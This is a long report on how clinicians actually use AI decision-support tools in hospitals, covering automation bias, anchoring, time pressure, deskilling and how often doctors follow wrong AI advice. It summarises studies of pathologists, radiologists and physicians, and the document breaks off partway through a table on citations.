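GPT-4 alone has outscored physicians who could consult it. Siden and colleagues suspected that the physicians had given the model too little of the case, but those who pasted in all of it scored no higher than the others. The difference may therefore lie in how the physicians used the model's answers.

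In the second phase of the study by Rahdari and colleagues, five clinicians first wrote a note to a specialist, as they would for a real referral, and then gave that note to the model as its prompt. They engaged more deeply with the answers than the seven who had used the model as they liked. With so few participants, writing the note before consulting the model is only a promising idea.

### Using it for something else

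The Brussels hospital built its assistant mainly to give physicians quicker access to information, which they had asked for in workshops. During the pilot, 29.5% of conversations began with a request for a summary and 29.2% with a search for particular facts. But 25.1% began with a question about possible diagnoses. One physician asked why a patient's oxygen level was falling, and the assistant suggested tuberculosis, which the team had not considered.

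Geriatricians also used the assistant to collect the data for a score that estimates a patient's risk of bleeding. It retrieved the data correctly but misapplied parts of the score, for example by not limiting one item to active bleeding. A hospital that tests only whether a tool finds facts correctly will miss this kind of error.

Scout, the tool used at Duke, has a narrower stated purpose. Its developers say it does not diagnose or recommend treatment, but users asked it to evaluate or derive something in 14.7% of tasks. This category includes calculations, eligibility checks, risk assessments and recommendations, so the share of tasks in which users wanted clinical advice is smaller by an unknown amount. The category made up 43.4% of registered nurses' tasks, but these nurses were a small, self-selected group who had joined before the general launch.

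Users of a chat tool choose its purpose each time they type a question. Shah and colleagues sorted the questions put to ChatEHR into 849 clusters of medical tasks, and they point out that no set of tests before launch can cover them all. People use general-purpose chatbots for an even wider range of tasks. *Real-World Usage Patterns of Large Language Models in Healthcare* analyzed 25,173 interactions with a secure chatbot at an academic medical center between December 2023 and May 2024. More than a third were unrelated to health care, and the most common task was writing professional messages. Qiu (2025) examined 106,942 physician queries to generative AI and found that physicians used it mainly for research but increasingly for clinical support.

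Clinicians also use risk scores for purposes they weren't designed for. They show the scores to patients and families to explain a danger or encourage treatment. Nurses told researchers that a score could help them justify keeping a patient in the hospital when a doctor wanted to send the patient home. When nurses use a score as evidence in such a disagreement, it's possible that neither they nor the doctor are checking whether it is right.

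### Hearing it from a colleague

Sepsis Watch, a tool in a US emergency department, estimates the risk that a patient will develop sepsis within four hours. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team had the job of alerting the emergency doctors to patients at risk. Researchers interviewed 15 clinicians about the tool for a study published in 2020.

The nurse had to persuade doctors to act on the score as well as pass it on. When a patient's blood pressure and pulse were stable, doctors saw no reason to treat. The nurse described having to explain repeatedly that the point of the prediction was to act before those signs changed.

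The doctors had good reason to hesitate, since treating a patient for sepsis they don't have can do harm. Clinicians using other early-warning tools also tended to reject predictions they could not confirm by examining the patient. The team behind one of these tools changed the timing of its alerts to match clinicians' own assessments. This makes the alerts easier to check but may reduce how much early warning they give.

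Relaying the advice through a nurse changes who reviews it. The doctor may hear only what the nurse thought worth mentioning, and may give it more or less weight depending on who the nurse is. A good nurse can add a valuable check by examining the patient first. But nobody checks the score if the nurse expects the doctor to do it and the doctor assumes the nurse already has. The San Diego sepsis alert, which also goes to the nurse first, carries the same risk.

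### Accepting it without the planned check

Stanford's training video for ChatEHR tells users to verify the output before using it for a decision. Shah and colleagues checked 719 summaries against the patients' records and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries contained at most one unsupported claim. In an earlier sample, the errors mostly concerned the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done what, and the general plan of care.

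It is not known how many of these errors users caught. About three-quarters of ChatEHR sessions consisted of a single question and answer, and only about 5% of users gave any feedback. Users may still have checked the answers against the original notes, which they can open without typing anything more into the chat. Feedback is also a poor measure of checking. In the Brussels pilot, physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, and one physician gave a thumbs-up to an answer while commenting that it had described the patient's eye surgery incorrectly.

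Some errors are hard to catch even when someone checks for them. In April 2026, clinicians at Duke who were testing a Scout prompt for writing discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. The developers then required the tool to copy medication information word for word and banned it from calculating doses. They caught the problem before any affected text reached a patient's chart.

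Duke also lets users save their own prompts and apply them to other patients. When only one person uses a prompt, the safeguard is that they check every output. By August 2026, users had run 752 saved prompts 15,322 times, and only two had completed the approval process for use across the health system. Yeh and colleagues defend this openness because restrictions had pushed clinicians to develop prompts in private documents that the hospital could not monitor. But safety then depends heavily on repeated checks by busy people, and careful checking will probably feel like a waste of time once a prompt has worked well on 30 patients.

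### Neglect and easy acceptance of the same tool

Some clinicians may ignore a tool that others in the same hospital trust too much. *Academic Detailing as a Health Information Technology Implementation Method* describes how emergency clinicians used software that identifies patients at risk of falling and prompts a referral. Asked about busy periods, one clinician said, "I would ignore the [CDS]", meaning the decision support. Another said, "I just do the referral". A third said conditions in the department would make no difference.

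Ten of the 16 clinicians generally agreed with the tool's assessments, so the second response may often have led to a suitable referral. But a clinician who always refers when busy will also refer patients the tool flagged by mistake.

Averages can hide this split. Suppose five of the ten doctors using a tool ignore every output and the other five accept every one. The hospital will record an acceptance rate of 50%, which looks as if the doctors are weighing each case, even though none of them is checking the outputs.

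The split also makes the tool harder to improve. Clinicians who became more likely to refer when busy mentioned the amount of text and the "hard stop", a screen they had to deal with before continuing. A hard stop is an obvious way to keep clinicians from ignoring the tool, but in a crowded department, agreeing can become the quickest way to get back to the patient. A hospital that adds a hard stop because use is low may just replace neglect with agreement given to save time, which also departs from the design.

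### Why laboratory studies miss these departures

In a typical experiment, participants judge a series of cases and see the AI's advice on each. The researchers decide when the advice appears, what it is for and who receives it, which rules out most of the departures from the intended use. Participants can't leave the tool closed if the advice appears automatically, and they have no colleague to relay it and no other patients waiting.

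*Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research* (Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which ten dental specialists diagnosed mouth lesions from photographs with AI help, so that the researchers could compare two versions of the software. One participant objected, "We don't actually work this way", and explained that in practice a diagnosis also depends on the patient's age and whether the patient smokes or wears braces. Others said they would consult such a tool only for complex or ambiguous cases, rather than for one picture after another.

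Experiments can overstate how often clinicians accept AI advice, as well as hide how often they ignore it. A long run of similar cases encourages participants to stop checking the advice, and those who see only a photograph have little to check it against. Turchi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that common study designs may produce some of the overreliance they measure. Laboratory error rates may therefore not hold on a ward, where clinicians know more about the patient but have less time.

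In field studies, a log may show that a doctor accepted the AI's advice, but researchers often don't know whether the advice was right or what the doctor would have done without it. In experiments, they can establish both by choosing cases with known answers and recording the doctor's judgement before the advice appears.

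## How does AI advice become an anchor, and does time pressure matter?

When a clinician sees an AI tool's output early, it can become the starting point for the clinician's own judgement. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that such anchoring can happen even with numbers unrelated to the question. AI output usually carries real information, so clinicians should often move towards it, but they risk doing so even when it is wrong.

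### From output to anchor

Suppose an emergency doctor sees a breathless patient who has a blood clot in the lung, and the software lists pneumonia as the most likely diagnosis. This suggestion can become an anchor in four steps.

1. The output arrives before the doctor has finished thinking, or before the doctor has started. Pneumonia becomes the starting point.
2. The doctor notices the evidence that fits. The fever and cough stand out, while the swollen calf gets less attention.
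3. Agreeing costs less than checking. The doctor can accept pneumonia with a click, but looking for a clot means examining the legs and ordering a scan.
4. Agreement makes the doctor more confident. The doctor and the software now seem to share an opinion, so the doctor stops looking.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) write in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that people start at the anchor and move away from it through mental effort, and may stop too soon when they are short of time.

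The main theory for the second step comes from Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of complacency and automation bias. They argue that attention is central to both problems. People who trust an aid tend to shift their attention from the raw data to other tasks. Because the aid is usually right, nothing goes wrong, and they learn to check even less. Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern in both experts and novices.

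People can withdraw attention in several ways. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied people supervising a simulated technical system with an automated aid. Some people who followed wrong advice had not checked all of the relevant data. Others had looked at data that contradicted the advice but discounted it or did not take it in.

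The third step can be rational for a doctor with many patients waiting. If an output is right 95% of the time and a proper check takes three minutes, the doctor will spend an average of one hour checking for every error found.

The fourth step would be reasonable if the two opinions were independent, because two doctors who separately diagnose pneumonia give stronger evidence than one. But a doctor who saw the software's diagnosis first has not given a separate opinion, so agreeing with the software adds much less evidence than it seems to.

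*MDEF-AI* proposes that clinicians may also stop looking when a tool they trust flags nothing, especially if they are busy, though nobody has yet tested this. The framework's example is software that finds 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. If a hospital required radiologists to write down their own assessment before opening a flagged finding, the rule would not help a patient whose nodule is among the 5% that the software misses, because there would be no flag to trigger it.

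### Measuring the pull

Researchers measure how far advice moves a numerical judgement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and the doctor settles on 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5, so the doctor has moved halfway to the advice. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted it fully. A doctor who reacts against the advice and lowers the estimate to 10% has a weight of −0.5. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero.

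The same relationship can be written as a weighted average, with *w* as the weight:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × first estimate + *w* × advice

A high weight isn't necessarily a bias. If the adviser is as accurate as the doctor and has judged independently, it is sensible to move about halfway toward the advice, a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people usually give advice from others less weight than that, about 0.3 on average. It also cites an average of about 0.54 for general practitioners who received an algorithm's estimate of cancer risk.

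Whether the move helps depends on the patient's real risk. If it is 45%, the doctor who moved from 20% to 30% reduced the error from 25 percentage points to 15. If it is 10%, the same move doubled the error from 10 points to 20. In both cases, the doctor rejected the AI's number and probably felt they had used their own judgement.

### Pathologists with and without a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues measured this anchoring effect in 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one other member of pathology staff. More than half of the 28 participants had over 15 years of experience. Each participant looked at 20 images of stained tissue and estimated the percentage of tumor cells.

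Pathologists routinely estimate the share of tumor cells in a sample, usually by eye, because counting cells takes too long. Genetic tests need enough tumor DNA to work, so if a pathologist overestimates the share of tumor cells in a sample with too few of them, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. The researchers used a threshold of 25%, the minimum for one common type of DNA sequencing.

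The participants first judged all the images without AI. Two weeks later they judged the same images with a working AI model's estimate on the screen, the cells it had detected, and examples that explained the estimate. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

| Measure | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
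|---|---|---|
| Mean error without AI, in percentage points | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Mean error with AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Coefficient on the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Coefficient on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Right judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Mean error in the overturned cases | 19.42 | 27.79 |

The AI made the experts more accurate overall. A statistical model, much like the weighted average above, predicted each expert's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's. In this model, a 10-point rise in the AI's estimate went with a rise in the final estimate of 4.1 points without a countdown and 4.8 points with one. A separate measure of reliance also rose with the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

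The experts could partly tell good advice from bad. The coefficient on the AI's advice was 0.74 when the advice was closer to the truth than their own first estimate. It fell to 0.30, still well above zero, when the advice was further from the truth.

Rosbach and colleagues counted a judgement as overturned when an expert first put the sample on the correct side of the 25% threshold for usability, the AI put it on the wrong side, and the expert's final estimate was also wrong. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, experts corrected a wrong first judgement after correct advice. The AI reduced the average error, but at the threshold it led experts to overturn slightly more correct judgements than it helped them fix. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among those where the AI was wrong and the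 expert was initially right.

The countdown did not make these reversals more frequent, but the errors were 8.4 points larger on average under it. This difference is the least certain of the main results, because the errors varied widely and each average rests on only 19 cases. A rough calculation that treats the cases as independent puts the difference between −4 and 21 points, so chance could explain it.

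The design also makes it hard to say how much of the change in estimates came from the AI, because no group judged the images a second time without it. Pathologists often disagree with their own earlier estimates, so an expert who said 20% in the first round might have said 30% two weeks later anyway. If the AI said 40%, that change would count as the AI's influence. The separate reliance measure also ignores the direction of change. An expert who went from 20% to 10% after seeing advice of 40% would score 0.25, even though the advice had either pushed the expert away from 40% or had no effect.

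The countdown applied to half of the images in the first round too, where it made the experts' own estimates less accurate. This may also have affected the coefficients, because a less reliable first estimate predicts the same expert's later estimate less well. Its coefficient would therefore tend to fall even if the expert did not rely more on the AI.

A timer on each image also doesn't closely reproduce the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of samples waiting. A pathologist there can spend two minutes on a difficult sample and make up the time on easy ones. The participants had no clinical information about the patient, and their mistakes harmed nobody. There were 28 of them, all volunteers from one professional network. The experiment is good evidence that experienced specialists move their estimates toward the AI's, even when the AI's are poor. It is weaker evidence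 that time pressure strengthens this effect, and it can't show by how much in practice.

### Whichever judgement comes first

The FDA assumes in its guidance that urgency increases automation bias. Experiments support this in some conditions and contradict it in others. Much of the disagreement seems to come from whether people see the advice before or after forming their own view.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two experiments with opposite results. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start of each task, and those who had more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Cao, Gomez and Huang showed the AI's suggestion only after people had given their own answer, and those who had more time for the final decision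 followed the AI more often.

Both results make sense if time pressure keeps people close to whichever judgement came first, whether the AI's or their own, because reconsidering takes time.

Swaroop and colleagues asked 316 members of the public to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. They measured overreliance, the tendency to agree with the AI when it was wrong. When the AI's recommendation came first, overreliance rose from 0.41 without time pressure to 0.59 with it. When people had to answer before seeing the recommendation, it rose less, from 0.36 to 0.44.

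People under time pressure were also faster when they saw the AI's recommendation first, taking 41 seconds per puzzle, compared with 55 when they saw it second. Their accuracy was about 75% in either order and 51% without AI. So an emergency department that hides the advice until the doctor has decided may reduce overreliance, but each decision will take longer.

An earlier experiment by the same team, in which each person worked both with and without a timer, found no clear increase in overreliance. People who had experienced the timer kept working quickly after it disappeared. Nobody has tested whether clinicians do the same, but if they do, habits from a busy shift could carry over to a quiet one.

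Not every result fits the explanation based on order. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged whether two photographs, shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, were of the same person. They answered, saw the decision of a facial recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They changed their answer in 17.7% of the 2-second trials and 14.8% of the 10-second trials, so the shorter time increased reliance even though the advice came after their first answer.

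The kind of time limit may explain this. Hua and colleagues limited how long people could see the faces but let them take as long as they liked to answer. People who had seen the faces for only two seconds made more mistakes at first, so they had more reason to switch. Having little time to examine the evidence is different from having little time to reconsider an answer, though a doctor may face both.

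People in that experiment did not accept significantly more of the system's errors when they had less time. But the system made only two errors at each speed, so the study could easily have missed a real increase.

Experiments with simulated baggage X-rays also give mixed results. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, Tobias Rieger and Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. An automated aid partly offset the harm from the shorter time, but only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. Another baggage study, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found no sign that people relied more on the aid when they had less time. Its aid was right 85% of the time, and people were more accurate without it, so they had little reason to rely on it.

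Extra reliance on an automated aid can help or harm, depending on how reliable the aid is. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* reports an experiment in which people looked for targets in images from a simulated drone. Those with less time depended more on the aid, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

None of these participants were clinicians making clinical decisions. But Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 clinicians from six health systems, who had limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 invented cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions with an AI summary of the case and a recommendation than with no AI, although some of the recommendations were wrong. The AI did not slow them down. The summary alone did not clearly improve decisions compared with no AI, but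 the study also found no clear difference between the summary alone and the summary with a recommendation.

The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already made an initial decision. It therefore often served as a check on their view, which may help explain the good result. This timing would be hard to reproduce in a real emergency, because information keeps arriving and the right moment for a recommendation may come too late to act on it.

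If order matters this much, time pressure could make clinicians follow one tool's advice more closely and another's less. A hurried nurse may stay closer to a sepsis alert that appears when the chart opens, while a hurried doctor who consults a chatbot after choosing a treatment may stay closer to the original plan. Busy doctors may also stop opening an optional tool, as they did with SHAKED later in their shifts.

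### Confidence without accuracy

AI help can make clinicians more confident even when it makes them less accurate. The pathologists rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each estimate, and the average rose from 3.30 without AI to 3.64 with it. Some of that rise was justified, since their estimates also improved.

In a 2021 pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions from invented cases, first by themselves and then with what they believed was an AI's opinion. When that opinion was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the share of correct treatment plans by 29. The doctors' confidence nevertheless rose by 5.7 points.

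In that study, doctors' confidence sometimes rose less than their accuracy. In everyday cases where the AI was right, correct diagnoses rose by 13.2 points, from 73.6% to 86.8%, and confidence rose by 12.7 points. In another set of cases with correct advice, correct diagnoses rose by 16.5 points and confidence by only 1.5. The doctors' confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether the advice had helped them.

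The effect may be strongest when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), which appears to analyze the same pathology experiment, examined cases in which the expert's first and final estimates were both wrong. The experts' average confidence was 3.87 when the AI was wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the first estimate, compared with 3.24 when the AI was further away.

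The experts also gave the AI more weight when its estimate was close to their own first estimate. The AI's coefficient was 0.60 in the cases of shared error and 0.43 when its estimate was further away. These coefficients need some caution because it is hard to determine statistically which of two close estimates an expert followed. The higher confidence could also come from images that looked clear but misled everyone.

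Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues also describe an earlier study of doctors judging whether ear infections would return. Almost none of the doctors changed a wrong diagnosis once the AI had agreed with it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors in the study. A rule that clinicians must look again when they disagree with the AI would not catch any of these errors.

People who are highly confident in their answer are less likely to reconsider it. In the face matching experiment, people who said they were guessing switched to the system's answer in about 30% of the trials in which it was right, while those who said they were definitely sure switched in only 6.7%. Their confidence protected them from the system's errors to the same degree.

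### Wrong labels that survive the evidence

Doctors should eventually learn from treating patients when a tool is wrong. If a drug works equally well in two groups, for example, a doctor who treats both should notice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online.

Each physician treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician saw each patient's label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

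In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups in the first experiment and 0 for both in the second.

| Experiment and AI label | Patients given the drug | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
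|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug useless, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians treated the groups differently and came to believe that the drug worked better in the group the AI had labeled "high". In the first experiment, this unequal treatment deprived patients of a useful drug. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients with the "high" label would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 with the "low" label.

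The labels' influence lasted partly because they shaped the evidence that physicians collected. In the second experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 23 patients with the "high" label, of whom about 16 recovered, and to about 11 with the "low" label, of whom about 8 recovered. The recovery rates are about the same, but a person who remembers recoveries and doesn't work out rates has twice as many to remember with the "high" label. To discover that the drug was useless, physicians had to withhold it often enough to see that untreated patients recovered just as well.

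This is the same problem faced by the doctor who looks only for signs of pneumonia, but spread over many patients. The AI's output influences the decision, which determines what the doctor can learn. In a real hospital the feedback would be slower and less complete, since many patients go home before anyone knows whether the treatment worked.

In the first experiment, the researchers also asked physicians how reliable they thought the AI was and what they thought of AI in general. Neither answer predicted how much a physician's use of the drug followed the labels, so a hospital can't assume that wrong classifications won't influence its sceptical doctors.

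The physicians may have behaved more sensibly than the results suggest. They knew nothing about the disease or the drug, had no other information about the patients, and had no reason to think the classification was untested. Doctors normally follow established classifications, and 60 patients is a small sample for overturning one. Vinas and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate bias from reasonable deference. But deference doesn't explain why physicians gave a useless drug a rating of 47 even in patients the AI predicted would respond poorly to it.

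The experiments also can't show whether physicians were responding to AI or to labels in general, because no group received the same labels from a human expert or treated patients without labels. The team had earlier found much the same pattern among members of the public, whose instructions did not attribute the labels to AI. Physicians may have followed the AI's labels for the same reasons people follow any official category.

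### Does routine use weaken unaided skill?

Clinicians need to be able to make a judgement without AI in order to check its advice. Greengrass describes three ways in which regular use could damage this ability. Clinicians may lose a skill they once had (deskilling), trainees may never develop it (never-skilling), or either group may learn to repeat the tool's mistakes in their own reasoning (mis-skilling). A hospital that looks only at results with the tool switched on may not notice any of these problems, because the tool can make up for the missing skill.

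In the pathology experiment, experts with more years of experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. This gives some indirect reason for concern, because younger clinicians may be more vulnerable to anchoring later if routine AI use prevents them from building that experience. But the experiment lasted two rounds and did not measure learning.

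The best-known direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others.

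The researchers compared only colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The difference of 6 percentage points remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The 19 experienced doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

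The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software over those months, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centers performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, up from 795 in the first. Doctors with a heavier workload may have examined each patient less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment didn't capture.

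Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations with AI, a lower rate than before they had any AI. If the software was helping, they should have found more than before, unless their own searching had become much worse. A busier schedule or patients with fewer adenomas would explain the low rates both with and without AI.

Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill they have practiced thousands of times. They may have kept the skill but changed a habit, for example by scanning the bowel less actively because they were used to the software drawing a box around anything suspicious. That would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention. Either change could lead doctors to miss adenomas, but the habit might disappear after a few weeks without the software, while a lost skill would take longer to restore.

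The study does not cover trainees, who may be at greater risk because they have less skill to fall back on. Greengrass recommends testing clinicians periodically with the AI switched off. Researchers would also have to test similar doctors who had never used the software, over the same months, to separate its effect from that of a busier clinic.

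## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice?

Published estimates range from about 6% to about 80%, mostly because researchers use different denominators. For example, the 7% of judgements overturned in the pathology experiment is a share of all assessments. Researchers who count only the cases with wrong advice get much higher figures. The most useful figure covers only cases where the clinician was right at first and the advice was wrong, because it shows how often wrong advice turns a correct decision into an incorrect one.

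### Early reviews

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) reviewed 74 studies, 30 of them in health care and most of the rest in aviation. Four health care studies compared clinicians' answers before and after they used a computer system. Clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases.

These figures are shares of all cases, so clinicians lost a larger share of the answers they originally had right. In one of the studies, clinicians were right in 29% of cases before using the system and in 50% afterwards. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases, or about a quarter of the cases they originally had right. But they must also have corrected a wrong answer in about 28% of cases, four times as many.

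Goddard also combined four studies that compared clinicians who received wrong computer output with those who did not. Three involved heart tracings, and one involved nurses checking drug infusion orders. Clinicians with the wrong output erred in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those without it. The combined estimate was a 26% higher risk of a wrong decision (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

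The 42% shows why a comparison group matters. Software and people often get the same cases wrong, so many clinicians who agree with a wrong output would have made the same mistake alone. Here the wrong output added about 12 percentage points to an already high error rate.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known figures for AI come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

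| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggested category that was too high, which in a clinic could lead to unnecessary tests.

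The radiologists did not rate the mammograms without suggestions, so the gap between 82.3% and 45.5% reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. If the very experienced radiologists would have scored 65% without suggestions, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 points and right ones raised it by about 17. The study also counted any wrong category as an error, even though some neighboring categories lead to the same follow-up.

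*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did include readings without AI. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. When the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% when they read the same scans without AI. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that false marks don't sway experts.

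Those errors involved something the AI had marked wrongly, but clinicians can also be misled when the AI marks nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. These omission errors suggest that readers treated the lack of a mark as evidence that the breast was healthy. The study had few readers, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a set of cases with many AI errors.

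### Physicians with AI training

Training in the use of AI does not reliably protect physicians from following wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional sources. For a randomly assigned half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to the journal summary service NEJM Clinician.

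Three physicians who did not know participants' group assignments graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those offered the flawed set. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The error-free group put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

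The errors affected only three of the six cases, so the gap in those three was probably closer to 28 points. But no group worked without AI, and as in the mammography study, part of the gap must come from the help that correct recommendations gave the other group. A physician who could not diagnose a case alone would score higher after a correct recommendation than after a wrong one, even if the wrong one had no effect on the diagnosis.

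The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the training reduced the effect, only that 20 hours of it did not eliminate the effect. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard.

### Two measures of reliance

To tell whether advice helped or harmed a clinician's judgment, researchers need to know what the clinician thought before seeing it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026) recorded this for 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. The physicians used CORA, a language model system that searches medical texts, answers a question and lists the passages it relied on.

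Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician:

1. chose an answer without help;
2. saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, and judged whether each passage supported that answer;
3. kept or changed the original answer.

Chanda and colleagues used two measures that count only the decisions where judging the advice well could change the result. Relative AI reliance is how often clinicians switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often clinicians kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

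Ideally, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 100%. A clinician who accepts all of the AI's advice has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%, while one who ignores all of it has the reverse. Together, the two measures distinguish careful judgement from blanket trust or rejection, which a single acceptance rate cannot do.

The published counts allow all 736 decisions to be sorted into four groups.

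| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

When the physicians' first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35.4%) and kept it in the other 31 (64.6%, the relative self-reliance rate). When their first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, they switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%, the relative AI reliance rate).

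Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Only 17 of those 23 changes followed wrong advice. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer and the physician changed it anyway, perhaps by accident or after reconsidering.

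The physicians corrected none of the 44 answers where both they and CORA were wrong. This fits the earlier evidence that an error is especially hard to notice when an AI has made the same one.

CORA alone was correct in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher by copying every answer. They rejected correct advice in 61 cases and gave up a correct answer after wrong advice in 17, so on these questions they lost more correct answers by relying on CORA too little than by relying on it too much.

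No group reconsidered its answers without seeing CORA, so some of the 110 corrections may have come from thinking again. The participants also answered exam questions rather than treating patients.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

In this study, citations helped physicians accept the AI's right answers but seemed to make it harder for them to reject wrong ones, even though citations are supposed to help clinicians check an AI's answers.

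| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
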